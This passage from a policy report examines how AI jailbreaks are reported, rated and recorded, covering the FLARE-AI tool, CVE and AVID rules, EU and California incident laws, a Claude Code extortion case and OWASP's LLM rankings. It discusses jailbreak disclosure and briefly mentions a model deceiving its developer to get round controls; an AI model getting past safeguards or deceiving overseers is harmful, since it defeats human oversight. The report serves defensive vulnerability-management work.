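FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool released on 1 July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions, deals with the first step. Longpre and colleagues designed it after studying 12 existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both companies' models. The forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only the CERT and Google forms asked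 whether the reporter had made the flaw public or was about to, which a rater needs to know to judge how easily attackers could discover it.

FLARE-AI's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which people can't legally submit as evidence. The answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can then download the report or send it to several developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central copy, which could be stolen.

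According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, reports can go straight into VINCE, the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. CERT/CC experts review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure to the affected companies.

FLARE-AI solves the problem of delivering flaw reports but leaves the rating to whoever receives them. The tool is new, and at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. A better form won't help if developers ignore the reports, as xAI apparently did with Barton-Cooper's email.

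### A standing government process

CNAS proposed a permanent process for handling jailbreaks, run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department. The agencies would collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry, rate it, and decide when to disclose it. The process would have supplied the test that the Fable 5 dispute most needed. Unlike a private clearinghouse, a government body can also weigh secret intelligence, such as evidence that a foreign group is using a jailbreak.

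In June the government had no such process. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and hadn't needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". They were judging the safeguards as a whole, so we can't infer how CAISI would have rated Amazon's technique.

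The government can itself be a party to the dispute, as it was here. The Cato Institute (2026) objects that the informal system leaves companies practically no way to contest a decision. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) calls for a clear, public process that also binds future administrations, since a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. Anthropic and Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, have both asked for rules to be set in law.

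Only part of what the government has built since then is public. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that officials finalised a voluntary framework for the most advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. The White House also launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July. According to Moussouris, it coordinates scanning, checks findings and prioritises repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle deals with flaws in ordinary software, including those that AI finds, so it doesn't fill the gap for jailbreaks.

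These remedies work best together because they suit different stages. The developer should give the first rating, since it has the logs and can start on a fix within hours. An outside body should check any rating that a researcher or an official disputes, and should be able to test other companies' models. The government should decide on measures such as a recall, under published rules and with a right of appeal, but it shouldn't be the only judge of severity when it is in a dispute with the company. Under this arrangement, in June 2026 Anthropic would have started work on a classifier at once while independent testers tried Amazon's technique on harder targets. Officials could have waited for those results before deciding on a recall, unless they had solid evidence that someone was already using the jailbreak to do harm.

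## Recording vulnerabilities and incidents, and checking ratings against them

To check a severity rating or reuse it for another model, people need to know what the rater tested and compared. The two sides in the Fable 5 dispute had no shared written record, and they may have been judging different evidence. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) had already proposed a dedicated AI vulnerability database, with a structured description of each model and new severity scores. Several collections of AI flaws and incidents now exist, but most serve other purposes.

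### What a record needs

The record below is for the "middling jailbreak" from the section on severity levels, the one that circulates among hobbyists and saves a competent hacker some time. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, release of 3 September 2026 |
| Safeguards during the test | Refusal training and the classifiers in use on 28 September; no identity checks |
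| Technique | Developer holds the prompt; fingerprint is public |
| Jailbreak test | 120 requests that weren't in the original report: 36 answers, 27 of them correct |
| Task test | 20 hacking tasks, with the same attempts and budget for every model: 8 solved with the jailbreak, 11 with the safeguards off |
| Moving baseline | Best open-weight model on 1 October 2026: 6 of the 20 tasks |
| Fixed baseline | Search engines and scanners of 2023: 2 of the 20 tasks |
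| Attackers who determine the rating | Competent hackers |
| CJS scores | Gain 2, breadth 2, ease 2, discoverability 2 |
| Level | Medium, with the illustrative bands |
| Second opinion | Outside rater: gain 1, other scores the same |
| Known misuse | None in the developer's logs for September |
| Date of rating | 1 October 2026 |
| Review due | 1 February 2027, or when an open-weight model solves 8 of the tasks |

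The test results provide little evidence for the Medium rating. The jailbroken model solved two more of the 20 tasks than the free one, a lead of 10 percentage points, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 29 points either way. The outside rater's lower gain score only reduces the sum from 8 to 7, which is still Medium. A gain score of 0 would have ended the scoring at None, so for anyone who doubts the rating, running more tasks is a better first step than arguing about breadth.

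Recording the parts separately also saves work later. If the developer strengthens its classifiers, someone can repeat the jailbreak test and keep the existing baseline. If a better open-weight model comes out, they only need to run the 20 tasks on it. If the record contained only the rating "Medium", they would have to repeat the whole assessment.

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the prompt. The same prompt always gives the same code, but nobody can turn the code back into the prompt. A fingerprint can therefore confirm that two reports describe the same prompt. Because changing one word changes the whole code, it can't show whether two different prompts use the same trick, so somebody both sides trust has to compare those prompts by hand.

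A record should also keep every earlier rating with its date. If a developer overwrites Medium with High after an attack, nobody can tell later whether the original rater saw the danger.

### Why jailbreaks rarely get a CVE number

The best-known record of flaws is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw in a product its own identifier. Log4Shell, for example, is CVE-2021-44228. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that more than 530 organisations can assign identifiers. Many are the companies that make the products.

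The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) don't exclude AI, and assigners may not decide a case solely on the type of technology. But the rules define a vulnerability as a flaw that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. A jailbreak that yields dangerous text harms none of these, so it falls outside the definition, and CVSS gives it 0.0 for the same reason.

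There are two possible ways round this. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy", and a developer's ban on writing exploits might count as one. Under another rule, getting past a detector isn't normally a vulnerability, but it can be if the product's maker explicitly claims that it detects a specific pattern and it fails to. Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5 blocks comes close to such a claim.

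In practice the supplier's opinion matters most, because the supplier usually gets the first chance to assign an identifier. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks from its policy and generally doesn't reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. If a supplier declines to assign an identifier to a flaw that is already public, a researcher could take the case to a higher body in the CVE programme, which has to decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability.

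Anyone arguing that a model's weakness should get a CVE identifier would probably lose the argument. NVIDIA argues that identifiers belong to applications and frameworks, and that a model's statistical behaviour, including its weakness against adversarial inputs, isn't a vulnerability as CVE defines it. Minutes of the CVE Board show a similar emphasis on applications over models in a discussion of draft guidance from the programme's AI working group.

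Keeping jailbreaks off the CVE list is reasonable. Assigners may give identifiers only to flaws that somebody has disclosed or intends to disclose, so a jailbreak that its finder plans to keep secret couldn't get one. Products that don't share code normally get separate identifiers, so a prompt that works on six companies' models could become six records, although it makes more sense to rate it once. An identifier also doesn't show how urgent a flaw is, as a speaker pointed out at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July.

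The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is for AI companies that discover large numbers of flaws in software. It doesn't cover jailbreaks of their own models.

### Where else a jailbreak could go

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of a US non-profit, accepts jailbreaks. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 rebuild that added 277 reports from published CVEs, automated testing tools, 0DIN's jailbreak scans and outside contributors. AVID uses "report" for one documented occurrence and "vulnerability" for a failure that recurs. It has paused adding vulnerabilities because the field has no agreed definition of one.

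AVID sorts reports by the strength of their evidence. The weakest kind is an "issue", seen in a handful of samples, and the strongest is a "detection", a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or passes a statistical test. These categories are useful, but they don't measure severity, so a prompt that reliably gets a model to recite song lyrics could rank above a single alarming answer about a pathogen. AVID lets organisations apply their own classification schemes to its reports, so a developer could add CJS scores and a baseline without waiting for AVID to adopt them.

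MITRE, the US non-profit that operates the CVE list, has two collections for AI. One, ATLAS, is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, illustrated with case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, which can help a rater estimate likelihood but not harm.

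MITRE's AI Incident Sharing scheme handles more sensitive material. According to MITRE, anyone can submit an incident, but only trusted contributors receive the anonymised data. CTID (2024), MITRE's centre for threat-informed defence, compares the scheme to one for sharing aviation safety data.

A private exchange between developers is the most natural place to record a dangerous jailbreak that isn't yet public. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes such an exchange, which the Forum's member companies agreed to in March 2025. It covers jailbreaks, so one developer can warn the others about a prompt that may work on their models too. But outsiders can't see the ratings or find out whether they were right.

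The remaining collections record harm. The AI Incident Database takes public submissions about harms and near harms from AI systems in use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new entries between May and July 2026. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, automatically finds incidents in news articles and includes hazards, events that could have led to harm.

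The table's figure for the size of the CVE list comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, and its figure for the size of ATLAS comes from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*.

| Collection | What it admits | Who submits | Size | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Disclosed security flaws in products | Authorised organisations | About 327,000 records in spring 2026 | Often a CVSS score |
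| AVID | Failures of general-purpose AI, including jailbreaks | Anyone, plus imports from other sources | 277 reports added in the 2026 rebuild | CVSS is optional |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques and case studies | Anyone can propose an entry | 42 case studies in November 2025, with later additions | No, only maturity |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Incidents in AI systems in use | Anyone | Not public | Not public |
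| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms | Anyone | Numbering had reached 1618 by July 2026 | Only in some added classifications |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Entries from the AI Incident Database | Nobody directly | Follows the AI Incident Database | Yes, for harm done |
| OECD monitor | Incidents and hazards in the news | Automatic collection | About 18,935 in November 2026 | Separates incidents from hazards |
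| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Member companies | Not public | Not public |

None of the public collections routinely records uplift. Their sizes aren't comparable, because a CVE record may describe a flaw that nobody ever exploited, while an entry in the AI Incident Database usually describes something that happened to someone. The OECD's total also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

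### When the law requires a report

Some laws set reporting thresholds that work like very coarse severity levels. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) list seven choices that designers of these systems have to make, including how far a risk must have turned into harm before anybody has to report it. Their definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm but didn't, but the main laws in Europe and California are narrower.

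The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

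The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, from July 2025, gives deadlines for the first report:

| What the model was involved in | Deadline after the developer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

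These deadlines are based more on urgency than on harm. A crippled power grid has an earlier deadline than a death, presumably because officials may still be able to limit the damage.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

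- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that comes true
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

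A jailbreak with no known victim meets neither law's threshold. The EU definition requires actual harm. Three of California's four categories do too, and the fourth covers deception by the model, not by its user. A developer could confirm that a public prompt gives anyone expert help with a pathogen and not have to report it as an incident until someone was harmed. The thresholds therefore can't replace a severity rating, which is most useful before anyone is harmed.

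California's threshold also misses harm that builds up over repeated attacks. A thousand attacks that each do $2 million of damage add up to $2 billion, but none of them comes near $1 billion.

SB 53 does contain a small test of uplift. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in substantially similar form, as long as the source isn't another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). Help would therefore still count even if a free open-weight model also gives it. This test is close to the search-engine baseline in the earlier gang example, against which the jailbreak rated High, compared with Low against open-weight models.

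### Comparing ratings with what happened

Researchers can test software vulnerability scores against attacks, because sensors and security companies observe many of them. They can count how many of the flaws that scored 9 were used in attacks, and how many of those that scored 5. EPSS is trained on this kind of data. At the CVE forum, Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence said that the number of disclosed flaws was growing much faster than the number attackers use, and that evidence of exploitation was a better guide to priorities than the volume of disclosures.

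A similar count for jailbreaks could easily mislead, because people search harder for misuse of jailbreaks they already consider serious. Suppose attackers use five out of ten jailbreaks rated High and two out of ten rated Low. The developer searches its logs more thoroughly for the High ones, and finds 80% of their misuse but only 20% of the misuse of the Low ones. On average, it will record 4 cases for High and 0.4 for Low. High-rated jailbreaks will then look ten times as likely to be misused as Low-rated ones, when they are actually 2.5 times as likely.

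Fast repairs distort the comparison the other way. Suppose one jailbreak would do $10 million of harm a year if left unblocked, and another would do $1 million. The developer rates the first High and blocks it after two weeks, by which time it has done about $400,000 of harm. It rates the second Low and leaves it alone for a year. The records then show more harm from the Low jailbreak, although both ratings were right.

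Developers could correct for both problems with fairly little work. They could search the logs for a random sample of low-rated jailbreaks as thoroughly as they do for high-rated ones. They could also record when each jailbreak first worked and when they blocked it, so that others can compare harm per week of exposure. Neither step helps with open-weight models, because the developer has no logs of their use.

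### What one extortion case reveals about uplift

Even a well-documented attack doesn't show what the attacker would have done without the model. The criminal mentioned in the section on scale, who extorted 17 organisations in a month, used Anthropic's Claude Code at nearly every stage, from scouting for targets and getting into networks to choosing which data to steal and how much to demand. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic, which reported the case in August 2025, called the attacker sophisticated, but Jackson and colleagues describe the same person as having limited technical skills.

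Anthropic said that attacks like this would otherwise have needed a team. That is a claim about uplift, and a plausible one, but it leaves open whether this person would have found a team, or found some other way. The numbers in the second column are invented:

| What the criminal would have done without Claude Code | Organisations extorted anyway | Added by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Given up for lack of a team | 0 | 17 |
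| Rented ready-made ransomware from another gang | 5 | 12 |
| Used a different AI agent | 15 | 2 |

Anthropic's account fits any of the three. The first seems doubtful for a sophisticated criminal, who could probably have extorted some organisations without AI. The third is doubtful because there were fewer good coding agents in 2025 than there are now. But a database entry listing 17 victims would be the same in all three cases.

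With the developer's logs, testers could narrow this down by listing the steps the agent completed and trying them on a practice network, using only the other models and tools available at the time. If none of the alternatives got past the first few steps, the third row would be very unlikely. If one of them did nearly as well as Claude Code, the uplift from Claude Code was probably small. No test can show what this person would have chosen to do, but raters don't need that much certainty to tell High from None.

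The case can't validate a jailbreak rating because CJS didn't exist until nearly a year later. To validate one, a developer would need to rate a jailbreak and then see someone use it.

### OWASP's 6,639 incidents

OWASP has compared expert opinion with events on a much larger scale. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks in software that uses language models, and earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, published in August, OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail to sort into categories. OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incident data one quarter, so that one year of noisy data couldn't overturn the vote.

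"Excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, was a leading problem in both the practitioner vote and the incident data, and it rose from sixth place to third. The vote and the data differed most on misinformation. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data. It rose from ninth place to seventh.

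Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on the incident data alone. OWASP says this is because companies fight it hard, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may well be true, and fast repairs distort the data on jailbreaks in the same way. But the data would look the same if practitioners overrated prompt injection. Invicti treats the low count as a sign that the defences are working, but nobody can infer that from a count of successful attacks.

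The weights don't fully explain the order either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored 3.5 at best (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, on which the vote and the data agreed, would have scored 2 if it came second in both, and would have ranked first. OWASP must therefore have averaged something else, such as vote totals, and that choice may affect the order as much as the incidents do.

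OWASP (2026) presents the exercise as a test of community expertise against real incidents. It improves on voting alone but is weak evidence about jailbreak ratings. OWASP ranked broad categories, so the result can't show whether a jailbreak rated High did more harm than one rated Low. Part of the data comes from vulnerability databases, which include flaws nobody has used and, if they follow CVE's rules, leave out most jailbreaks. Much misinformation involves no attacker, so there is no uplift to measure.

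Companies could test OWASP's explanation by publishing how many attacks they blocked as well as how many succeeded. Suppose a company faces 1,000 prompt injection attempts one year and 10,000 the next, and 10 succeed each year. The incident count alone wouldn't show that attempts rose tenfold or that the share that succeeded fell from 1% to 0.1%.
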